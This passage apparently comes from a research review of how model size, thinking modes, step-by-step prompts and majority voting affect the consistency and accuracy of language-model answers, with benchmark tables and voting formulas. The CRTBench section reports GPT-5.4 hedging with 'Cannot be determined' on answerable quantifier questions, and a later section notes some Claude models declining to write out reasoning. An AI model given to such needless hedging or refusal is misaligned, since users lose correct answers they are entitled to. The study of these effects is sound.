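The clearest case of consistency improving without accuracy improving is the 1.7B model on SimpleQA. Thinking cut its mismatch rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, but its accuracy stayed at 1.1%. Its grades became more uniform because it declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. It declined 62.4% of the questions without thinking, but with thinking it declined only 21.1% and answered 77.8% incorrectly.

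The smallest model shows the reverse. Without thinking, it got nothing right on SimpleQA but had the lowest mismatch rate of the six models, because it declined to answer 90.3% of the questions. Thinking made it attempt most of them, and its mismatch rate tripled.

A model that gives nearly every question the same grade will have a low mismatch rate even if wording affects its answers at random, much like the constant-answer baseline in Elazar and colleagues' study. To estimate how much of the agreement arises this way, we assume that the grade for the original wording is independent of the most common grade. For the 0.6B model without thinking, 90.3% of the original grades and 98.4% of the most common grades were "not attempted", so the two would match on about 89% of questions by chance. The model's actual mismatch rate of 9.1% is only slightly below the 11% this predicts. The table shows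 the same calculation for every model size, without and with thinking.

| SimpleQA | Wrong answers | Not attempted | Actual mismatch rate | Mismatch rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.7 → 61.2% | 90.3 → 38.2% | 9.1 → 28.4% | 11 → 49% |
| 1.7B | 36.5 → 77.8% | 62.4 → 21.1% | 21.8 → 13.7% | 45 → 34% |
| 4B | 49.9 → 71.7% | 48.5 → 26.6% | 20.3 → 18.8% | 52 → 41% |
| 8B | 48.0 → 39.9% | 49.0 → 57.8% | 16.3 → 20.2% | 52 → 51% |
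| 14B | 70.2 → 36.8% | 24.8 → 60.0% | 16.3 → 19.2% | 47 → 49% |
| 32B | 67.8 → 50.1% | 28.0 → 46.1% | 15.0 → 20.5% | 47 → 53% |

Relative to chance, the smallest model without thinking is by far the least consistent, and the 8B and 32B models without thinking are the most consistent. Thinking made the two smallest models more consistent relative to chance but made the four larger ones less so. So on obscure facts, where extra reasoning cannot supply missing knowledge, thinking seems to make the larger models less consistent about whether to answer.

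On MATH-500 without thinking, the 8B model was less accurate than the 4B model (81.1% against 90.5%), yet its grades varied less. Two randomly chosen wordings of a problem got different grades about 4% of the time for the 8B model and 7% for the 4B model. When Faghih and colleagues compared the models' numerical answers instead, the answers differed 11% of the time for both models. The 8B model was therefore more consistently wrong only in that its answers more often got the same grade. These differences are uncertain because the comparison covers only about 140 problems.

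### Why consistency may not improve smoothly

Consistency could fall and then rise as models grow. A very weak model may be consistent because it gives one fixed answer or always declines to answer. A middling model can answer some questions correctly in one wording but not in another. A strong model answers nearly every question correctly, so its answers have little room to vary.

TruthfulQA fits this account fairly well. With thinking off, the gap between the share of questions a model got right in at least one wording and the share it got right in every wording was 35 points at 0.6B, 30 at 1.7B and 46 at 4B, then fell to 31 at 32B. The 1.7B model had both the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. With thinking on, the gap was widest at 1.7B, where accuracy was 53.1%, and much narrower for the larger models. On GSM8K, even the smallest model got well over half the questions right, so the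 mismatch rate should only fall with size, and it mostly does.

Small models stick to one answer only in some cases. The 0.6B model did so on SimpleQA, as did LLaMA-13B on the before-and-after questions. But on TruthfulQA, the 0.6B model declined half of the questions, got about 30% wrong and 20% right, and had one of the highest mismatch rates. Accuracy also doesn't always show how much a model's answers can vary. None of the six models got more than 5% of SimpleQA right, yet their mismatch rates ranged from 9.1% to 28.4% because they switched between answering wrongly and not answering.

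The account also explains why larger models sometimes have both higher accuracy and a higher mismatch rate. From 14B to 32B without thinking, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.2%, and the mismatch rate rose from 11.7% (43 of 369 questions) to 13.7% (53 of 388). However, the rise in the mismatch rate could easily be chance.

### Having a model paraphrase the question itself

A model that answers a question correctly only in some wordings might do better if it sees several at once. Faghih and colleagues tested this with a method they call self-paraphrasing. In a single prompt, they ask the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one final answer.

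Chain-of-thought prompting increased the number of correct answers for six of the seven models tested on part of SimpleQA. The gains were small, and wrong answers usually increased by more. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Qwen 3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% wrong. Only GPT-4.1 improved without many new errors, going from 39.4% to 41.8% correct while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%. GPT-4o answered fewer questions, giving fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

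Faghih and colleagues take the gains as a sign that paraphrasing helps models retrieve learned information. For the weaker models, a simpler explanation is that the longer prompt made them less likely to decline to answer. Of the questions it attempted, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 19% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 15% with self-paraphrasing. The published results cover only accuracy, so they do not show whether the method makes answers more consistent.

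### Random errors on hard questions

Deterministic decoding leaves out the variation between repeated runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI* by collecting 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten sets of worked examples. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the consistent error in its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average and covers mistakes that another run might correct.

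In one experiment, Qwen 3 models of different sizes answered MMLU questions with thinking on. To sort them by difficulty, the questions were grouped by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, because accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on the easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

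A larger model can vary less than a smaller one even when variance makes up more of its error. Suppose a small model's error consists of 40 units of bias and 10 of variance, and a large model's consists of 10 and 5. The large model has half the variance, but variance makes up 33% of its error instead of 20%. On hard questions, consistent mistakes decreased faster than random ones as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues also found that reasoning length predicted the share of variance better than model size did.

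### Separating size from training

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can matter as much as a large difference in size. In the LLaMA results from Qiu and colleagues, a 7B model with chat training contradicted itself on 70.1% of before-and-after pairs, close to the 65.8% for a model ten times its size without chat training.

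The benefit of instruction tuning depends on model size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that tuning raised LLaMA3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2% on MATH-500, while models with more than 70 billion parameters did about as well without it. When the prompt included worked examples with written steps, the base LLaMA3-70B scored 95.4% on GSM8K and the tuned version scored 91.5%. The paper's charts count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so they don't measure how reliably a model solves problems.

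Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with size in thinking versions of Qwen 3 than in instruction-tuned versions without thinking. But they scored the versions without thinking by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, without letting the models write anything. So the faster rise could come from the training, the written reasoning or the method of scoring.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) controlled the training more tightly. They had a large Qwen 3 model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model gained from training on answers with reasoning rather than without it, when the prompts covered general subjects.

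| Test questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |

Size made a difference even with the same training. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning hurt the smallest model and helped the largest, much as in the 2022 results. But on general open-ended questions, the 1.5B model gained the most. When Boizard and colleagues trained the 0.5B model with only mathematics prompts, it lost 23.6 points on those open-ended questions instead of gaining 16.4. The size at which reasoning starts to help therefore depends on the type of question and the training prompts.

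Boizard and colleagues measured only accuracy. The closest to a fixed-size comparison of consistency is between two 8B Llama models that Faghih and colleagues tested. On SimpleQA, Llama 3 had a mismatch rate of 15.7% and Llama 3.1 only 2.6%. Llama 3.1 declined to answer 95.9% of the questions, compared with 57.5% for Llama 3, so a difference in how the two models respond to uncertainty affected measured consistency more than varying size from 1.7B to 32B did in the Qwen 3 family with thinking turned off.

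## Step-by-step prompts on recent models

Researchers can test the effect of adding a step-by-step instruction to a recent model's prompt, or of turning on or raising the model's built-in reasoning. A result for one change may not hold for the other. GPT-4's marginal gain on the before-and-after test in 2023 came from a step-by-step prompt. The Qwen 3 models became more consistent on mathematics when Faghih and colleagues turned on the models' built-in reasoning.

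### More right answers, but fewer questions always right

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the instruction on eight models. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking. The step-by-step prompt added "Think step by step." The default prompt added nothing and let the model choose the form of its reply.

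Five of the models had no built-in reasoning. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that each model answered correctly in all 25 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on this measure, by 10.1 points, while GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three models got significantly worse. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell by 17.2 points, or 34 questions, even though its average accuracy rose. Another, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the largest gain in average accuracy of the five models.

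Most models wrote a short chain of thought under the default prompt, so the gains over the direct prompt partly reflect the harm of forbidding written steps. Meincke and colleagues warn that asking for an answer with no explanation can therefore lower a model's accuracy. Written steps also added 5 to 15 seconds per request for the ordinary models.

The remaining three were reasoning models, so the experiment tested whether the instruction improved on their built-in reasoning. It made little difference to average accuracy, which rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests with the instruction took 10 to 20 seconds longer.

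Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less reliable. The share of questions it got right in all 25 runs fell by 13.1 percentage points (26 questions), but the share it got right at least 90% of the time fell by only 7.1 points (14 questions). The number of questions with one or two mistakes therefore rose by 12, so much of the lost reliability came from occasional mistakes on questions the model could usually answer.

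### How the average can rise while reliability falls

A single wrong answer in 25 runs removes a question from the count of those always answered correctly. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting all 25 runs right. At 95% the chance is 28%, and at 90% it is 7%. Small losses in accuracy on easy questions can therefore cause a large drop in this count. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had missed each of those 34 questions just once, its average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.7 points.

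Written steps can cause such slips because they add more random choices that can affect the answer. A model that answers a multiple-choice question directly may sample little more than one letter, and if it gives the right letter a probability very close to one, it will choose that letter almost every time. A chain of thought contains hundreds of sampled tokens, and an unlucky choice early on can lead to a wrong conclusion. On a hard question, however, the direct answer is usually wrong, and working through the problem gives the model a better chance of answering correctly.

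The table shows both effects for 100 imaginary questions:

| Questions | Accuracy with direct answers | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 very easy | 100% | 100% |
| 20 easy | 100% | 95% |
| 60 hard | 10% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | 46% | 57% |
| Expected share right in all 25 runs | 40% | 26% |

This matches Meincke and colleagues' explanation that written steps help on difficult questions but introduce errors on easy ones. Their count cannot prove it, though, because a question the model now always gets wrong lowers the count as much as one it now gets wrong only once.

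### Why the before-and-after test gave the opposite result

Qiu and colleagues found that having models write out their steps reduced contradictions, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In the GPQA experiment, average accuracy rose, but several models became less reliable. The two experiments measured different kinds of consistency. Qiu and colleagues compared answers to two related questions and used greedy decoding for the models that wrote their answers, so they did not measure how much an answer varies between runs.

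Variation can improve a model's logical consistency while lowering its run-to-run consistency. Imagine a model that always answers "yes" to both the "before" and the "after" question. It is perfectly consistent from run to run, but it contradicts itself on every pair. Now suppose that, with written steps, the model answers each question correctly with a probability of 0.8. It then contradicts itself on only 32% of pairs, but two runs of the same question agree only 68% of the time.

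In this example, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Whether it rises in practice depends on how much the written steps help with the task. They help more with problems that require calculation or several linked inferences, such as many in GPQA, than with comparing two events from a short article.

### Instruction and reasoning effort on logic questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested both changes on the same questions. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 question families, each made up of a base question and four rewordings that change its logical form in a known way.

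One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The rewordings are:

- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The answer is still "yes".
- **Double negation:** the question asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The answer is still "yes".
- **Negation flip:** the question asks whether the ground is not wet. The answer becomes "no".
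- **Passive voice:** the question asks whether the ground is made wet. The answer is still "yes".

Some families use other rewordings, such as using negation to swap "all" and "some". The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are correct. Their "family consistency" is therefore a strict measure, like the Consistent-Acc score of Elazar and colleagues. They report it alongside accuracy on the base questions:

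| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Family consistency would be lower than base accuracy even if the rewordings were no harder, because a model must answer all five versions correctly. But if GPT-5.4-mini had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of families instead of 60.3%. With reasoning off, changing the grammar to the passive hardly affected its answers, which matched those to the base question in 98.7% of families. Its answers to the contrapositive, which moves the negations, matched in only 72.4%.

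The step-by-step instruction made almost no difference. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 61.7%, a gain of five families out of 350. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, both with reasoning off and at high effort. None of these changes was statistically significant.

High reasoning effort had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4-mini. With the prompt unchanged, the model got all five versions right in 88 more families, which raised family consistency by 25.1 points. Base accuracy, measured on the original questions, fell from 98.9% to 96.0%, or by ten questions.

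Gu and Chen conclude from the instruction's failure that the inconsistency reflects the models' capabilities and not the prompting technique. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-5.4-mini could handle most of the rewordings when its built-in reasoning was on. Asking for written steps did not make the model use that ability.

o4-mini had the best family consistency even though it is older than GPT-5.4. Gu and Chen suggest that models built for reasoning may avoid the trade-off between base accuracy and consistency. This rests on one model, which differs from the GPT-5.4 models in more than its reasoning.

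### Why high effort did not help GPT-5.4 overall

GPT-5.4's family consistency was the same at both settings because large gains and losses cancelled out exactly. The table gives the number of families that it answered entirely correctly in each category, out of 50:

| Category | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("it is not the case that it is not true...") | 25 | 47 |
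| Propositional logic | 43 | 50 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 | 49 |
| Syllogisms | 47 | 47 |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 50 | 50 |
| Inference over several steps | 50 | 50 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 46 | 10 |

Without the quantifier questions, high effort would have raised family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%, with base accuracy at 99.7% either way.

All of GPT-5.4's errors on the 250 quantifier questions were answers of "Cannot be determined", which always counted as wrong under the answer key. The model gave this answer five times with reasoning off and 119 times at high effort, so its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.4%.

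These errors also made the model's answers contradict each other. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions but to 38 of the 50 double negations. Only five of the 119 errors fell outside the base questions, double negations, negation flips and quantifier rewordings, and a family with all five answers wrong would need one of those five. So in at least 35 of the 40 families that failed, the model answered one version correctly and another with "Cannot be determined".

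Gu and Chen describe this as overcautious hedging. The answer key might also contribute. In traditional logic, "all the guests are doctors" implies that some guests are doctors, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there might be no guests. If some of the quantifier questions depend on this implication, a model that reasons for longer might notice the missing assumption. This is only a conjecture, since Gu and Chen reviewed every base question for logical correctness and describe the inferences as valid, but readers could check it once the questions and outputs are public.

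### A case of more agreement and less accuracy

The scores for individual rewordings seem to contain an example of the pattern that Qiu and colleagues reported. Gu and Chen define these scores as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reworded one right. GPT-5.4 at high effort cannot have been scored this way, because its double-negation score was 95.4% but it got only 92.9% of base questions right. The figures do fit a count of families in which the two answers matched, right or wrong.

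If that is how the researchers calculated the scores, high effort raised agreement on double negations from 326 to 334 of the 350 families. But the model got at least 38 of the double-negated questions wrong at high effort, and at most 28 with reasoning off. Agreement rose even though accuracy fell because answering "Cannot be determined" to both versions counts as a match. The rise is small, but the example shows how built-in reasoning, like a prompt, can make a model more consistently wrong.

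As a strict measure, family consistency does not show this shift.

### Thinking modes on common sense and moral questions

*BrainBench* compared thinking modes on 100 short puzzles that most adults would find easy. In one, a person has to return a rental car to an office across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The prompts contained no step-by-step instruction, so any difference came from the mode.

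Thinking raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of questions that the model answered correctly every time rose by three points for Claude, from 71% to 74%, but by only one point for GPT-5.4, from 63% to 64%. So GPT-5.4's extra right answers came mostly on questions that it still sometimes got wrong.

*BrainBench* describes ten runs of each question, but its totals are out of 300 answers, which implies three runs. In that case, GPT-5.4's overall gain is ten answers, which could easily be chance. The results for each type of puzzle are even weaker evidence, because each type has only five questions, or 15 answers. GPT-5.4's 26.7-point loss on physics puzzles is four answers. On puzzles about the scope of a word, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 20, so the results do not support a general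 rule about where thinking helps.

Moral questions have no answer key, so they can only be used to test whether thinking changes consistency, not accuracy. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used 100 scenarios and sampled three answers to each from five models, with thinking on and off. The models were asked to give their verdict before their reasons, so with thinking off, the written reasons probably came too late to affect the verdict.

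Thinking did not improve paraphrase consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each fell from ten matching pairs out of ten to nine, and the other three models stayed the same.

Verdicts changed more often when the researcher changed the people in a scenario, such as their nationality, age or religion. Each of ten scenarios had three versions. With thinking off, the verdict differed between versions in three scenarios for DeepSeek-V3.1, two each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and one each for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash. With thinking on, it differed in one scenario for each model. This is encouraging, but the total fell only from nine cases to five.

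Thinking also changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably random, since verdicts on up to seven of the 100 scenarios varied between samples in the same mode.

The amount of reasoning also varied widely between models. Qwen3.5 used an average of 2,639 reasoning tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 used 84, and Claude used only 33, or about one or two sentences. The small effect on Claude's verdicts is therefore weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. For Gemini, the comparison was between minimal and low thinking, because its lowest setting did not switch reasoning off completely.

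*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* also reports that thinking increased agreement between models on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without thinking. On average, the number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But these scenarios were selected for that initial disagreement, so some convergence would be likely even if thinking had no effect. On the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and in four of them one model disagreed with the rest after thinking.

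### What developers now recommend

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now mostly advise developers to control reasoning through settings instead of step-by-step prompts. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells users of its reasoning models to avoid chain-of-thought prompts, because the models already reason internally and an instruction to think step by step can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI wrote the guide for o3, o4-mini and related models and now files it with its older documentation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers to describe the desired outcome and leave out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

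Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* suggests that developers who used chain-of-thought prompts to force older models to reason should try a simpler prompt with a medium or high thinking level. It warns that complicated prompts written for older models may cause the newer ones to over-analyse. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a general instruction and adding explicit steps only if the result isn't good enough.

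Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a general request such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a step-by-step plan written by hand. It recommends chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when built-in thinking is off. Some Claude models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning, and for those Anthropic recommends relying on built-in thinking.

Worked examples can still be useful. Anthropic says they shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its own thinking, and Google also recommends them for its thinking models. But in its older guide, OpenAI advises developers to try a prompt without examples first.

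This practical advice comes from the companies that sell the models, without test scores like those that Meincke and colleagues published. It fits their results for reasoning models but doesn't settle whether the instruction makes answers more consistent, because the guides mainly cover quality, speed and cost.

The original comparison between step-by-step and direct answers is no longer possible on some current models. Thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, although Opus 5.5 may answer an easy question directly. Anthropic found that, at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still thought when told to answer without deliberating. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can. An experimenter can compare low effort with high effort on an always-on model, but has no true direct answer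 to use as a baseline.

Run-to-run consistency has also become harder to measure. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 models when reasoning is on, and Google strongly recommends leaving it at its default on Gemini 3 models. Researchers therefore have to run each question many times, which costs more when every run includes a long chain of thought.

### Why the instruction now has so little effect

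The best explanation for the small gains of o3-mini and o4-mini is that they already reason by default, so the instruction was mostly redundant. Reasoning by default also explains why ordinary models gain more when the comparison prompt forbids an explanation than they would if it allowed one.

Default reasoning is a less clear explanation for the CRTBench result. Gu and Chen ran GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, and their plain prompt asked for exactly one of three answers. If the model gave only the answer, the step-by-step instruction added written steps that fixed almost nothing. If it wrote out steps anyway, those steps still left mistakes in 139 of the 350 families. In both cases, high reasoning effort helped in a way that ordinary written steps did not. It may have produced longer chains or more checking, and comparing the length and content of the replies would help show which.

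Scores near the ceiling explain some of the other small effects. GPT-5.4-mini missed only four of the 350 base questions with reasoning off, so no method could have raised its base accuracy by more than about one point. The moral judgment study also left little room for improvement on paraphrases. But a model can score high on single questions and still have much room to improve in consistency. GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency could have risen by almost 40 points, but the instruction raised it by 1.4.

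Some errors also remain however much a model writes. Three of the puzzles in *BrainBench* were never solved by any of the eight models and modes. GPT-5.4 got the same number of syllogism families entirely right, 47, with reasoning off as it did at high effort. On the quantifier questions, longer reasoning even turned right answers into refusals to commit.

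## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

Self-consistency voting replaces a single chain of thought with many. Wang and colleagues described the method in 2022 in three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt. For arithmetic, they used the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written.
2. Sample several chains instead of following one greedy chain.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain and return the most frequent one.

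If the m sampled answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for each answer, and "arg max" picks the answer with the highest count. If five chains for the cafeteria question end in 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9, the method returns 9. Researchers usually call this majority voting, but an answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

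The idea behind the method is that correct chains end in the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect chains tend to end in different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the whole chain, adjusted for length. With Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K word problems, weighted voting scored 74.1%, about the same as the 74.4% from simple counting. The adjusted probabilities were nearly equal for all the chains, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

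### Results in 2022

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and compared the vote with a single greedy chain. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the range of gains across six arithmetic tests.

| Model | GSM8K, one greedy chain | GSM8K, vote of 40 | Gains on six arithmetic tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 to 6.8 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 9.1 to 23.9 |
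| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 6.7 to 23.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 2.2 to 17.9 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 1.8 to 17.9 |

The paper's summary lists gains of 3 to 6 points for UL2-20B, the smallest model, and 9 to 23 points for LaMDA-137B and GPT-3. But five of the 12 GPT-3 gains were smaller than 9 points. The two smallest, 2.2 and 3.8 points, came on tests where the newer version of GPT-3 was already over 89% accurate with one chain of thought. The largest gain on GSM8K was 17.9 points, for both PaLM-540B and the newer GPT-3.

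Voting did not improve accuracy where the chains contained no useful signal. On a test of whether a coin is still heads up after four possible flips, UL2-20B got 50.4% right with one chain and 50.5% with the vote, both about the same as random guessing.

### What more votes converge to

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p on each run. With an odd number K of independent votes, the right answer wins with probability

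Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K.

C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K votes are right. With five votes and p = 0.6, the formula adds the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes, which gives 34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8% = 68.3%. At p = 0.4, the same formula gives 31.7%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions it usually gets wrong.

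The next table applies this to a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. The last column shows how often two independent runs of the whole voting procedure return the same answer.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.6 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Average accuracy | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 50% | 56.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 50% | 74.0% |
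| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Run-to-run consistency rises from 52% to 96%, while accuracy stays at exactly 50%. With 101 votes, the model is almost always right on half of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest.

As the number of votes grows, the result converges to the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved this for questions with any fixed set of answers. They measure a question's difficulty as the probability of the most common wrong answer minus the probability of the right one. With enough votes, the result will be right if this difference is negative and wrong if it is positive.

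With more than two possible answers, the right answer can therefore win the vote even if the model is wrong on most runs. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 fact-checked a claim with four possible verdicts. It chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over enough runs picks the wrong one. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly, at 22% for each of the other three verdicts, 34% would have been enough for the right verdict to win.

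The calculation assumes that p stays the same and that the votes are independent, meaning one run's answer does not affect another's. Separate requests with the same prompt and settings come close to meeting these assumptions, but a debate in which copies of a model read each other's answers does not. Even independent runs can share a mistake. If a model misreads a question in 60% of its chains, more votes will make the resulting wrong answer more likely to win. The same risk arises when developers train a model on its own majority answers instead of an answer key.

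Voting also handles each question separately, so it doesn't compare the two answers in the before-and-after test. It still reduced contradictions on that test for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Real tests mix questions on which voting helps with questions on which it hurts. Chen and colleagues showed that accuracy can then rise with the first few votes and fall with later ones. Take a test in which the model gets 60% of the questions right with probability 0.85 and the rest with probability 0.4, again with two possible answers:

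| Votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 71.1% |
| 7 | 70.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% |
| No limit | 60.0% |

Five votes are enough to get nearly all of the easier questions right. More votes barely improve accuracy on these questions but keep lowering it on the harder ones, where the vote between the two answers is close and takes longer to settle.

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of votes in this situation. If α is the share of easier questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a right answer on the easier and harder ones, the best number is approximately

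K* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the test above, this gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five votes. The paper's theorem on when accuracy rises or falls appears to have the conditions on α reversed. As printed, it implies that accuracy in this example would rise forever.

Accuracy can also do the opposite, dipping at first and then recovering, if the model only slightly favors the right answer on the easier questions and nearly always gets the harder ones wrong.

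When the researchers had GPT-3.5 check 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a real fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. When they separated the claims by difficulty, accuracy rose steadily on the easy ones and fell steadily on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. They could also estimate the best number of calls from a small set of questions, but only if they already knew the right answers.

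### Agreement as a measure of confidence

An answer that wins 38 of 40 votes seems more likely to be correct than one that wins 15. Some systems therefore use the share of votes as a confidence score, for example to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model.

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested such scores on 11 models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question. They compared three ways to turn the votes into a score:

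- **Agreement** is the winning answer's share of the votes.
- **The gap between the top two** is the winner's share minus the runner-up's share.
- **Entropy** takes all the answers into account and gives a higher score when the votes are concentrated on a few of them.

Suppose the top answer gets 50% of the votes. Agreement is 0.5 whether the runner-up gets 49% or nine other answers share the rest equally. The gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.44 in the second, so it distinguishes a near tie between two answers from a clear lead.

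Lyu and colleagues compared the confidence scores using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The alternatives to voting included asking the model how confident it was and using the probabilities it gave to its own text. Of these, they tested only the text probabilities on the open models.

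| Model | Brier score, agreement | Brier score, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.474 |
| Olmo-7B, trained on human feedback | 0.268 | 0.523 |

Agreement did better than the alternatives for every model in the table, but for the weaker models it was barely better than a constant 50%, or slightly worse. Three to five samples gave a much better estimate than one, and the benefit usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

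Written steps also made the scores more reliable for the larger models. Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?*, found a related effect in two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2 70B. They gave the models arithmetic problems without asking for steps, and sorted responses of up to 100 tokens into ten bands by length. They kept sampling until every problem had ten responses in each band, so that easy problems could not dominate any band.

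The most common answer received about the same share of the votes in every length band, but it was right much more often when the responses were longer. Longer responses were also more likely to contain step-by-step reasoning. The same level of agreement can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy, depending on how the model reached its answers.

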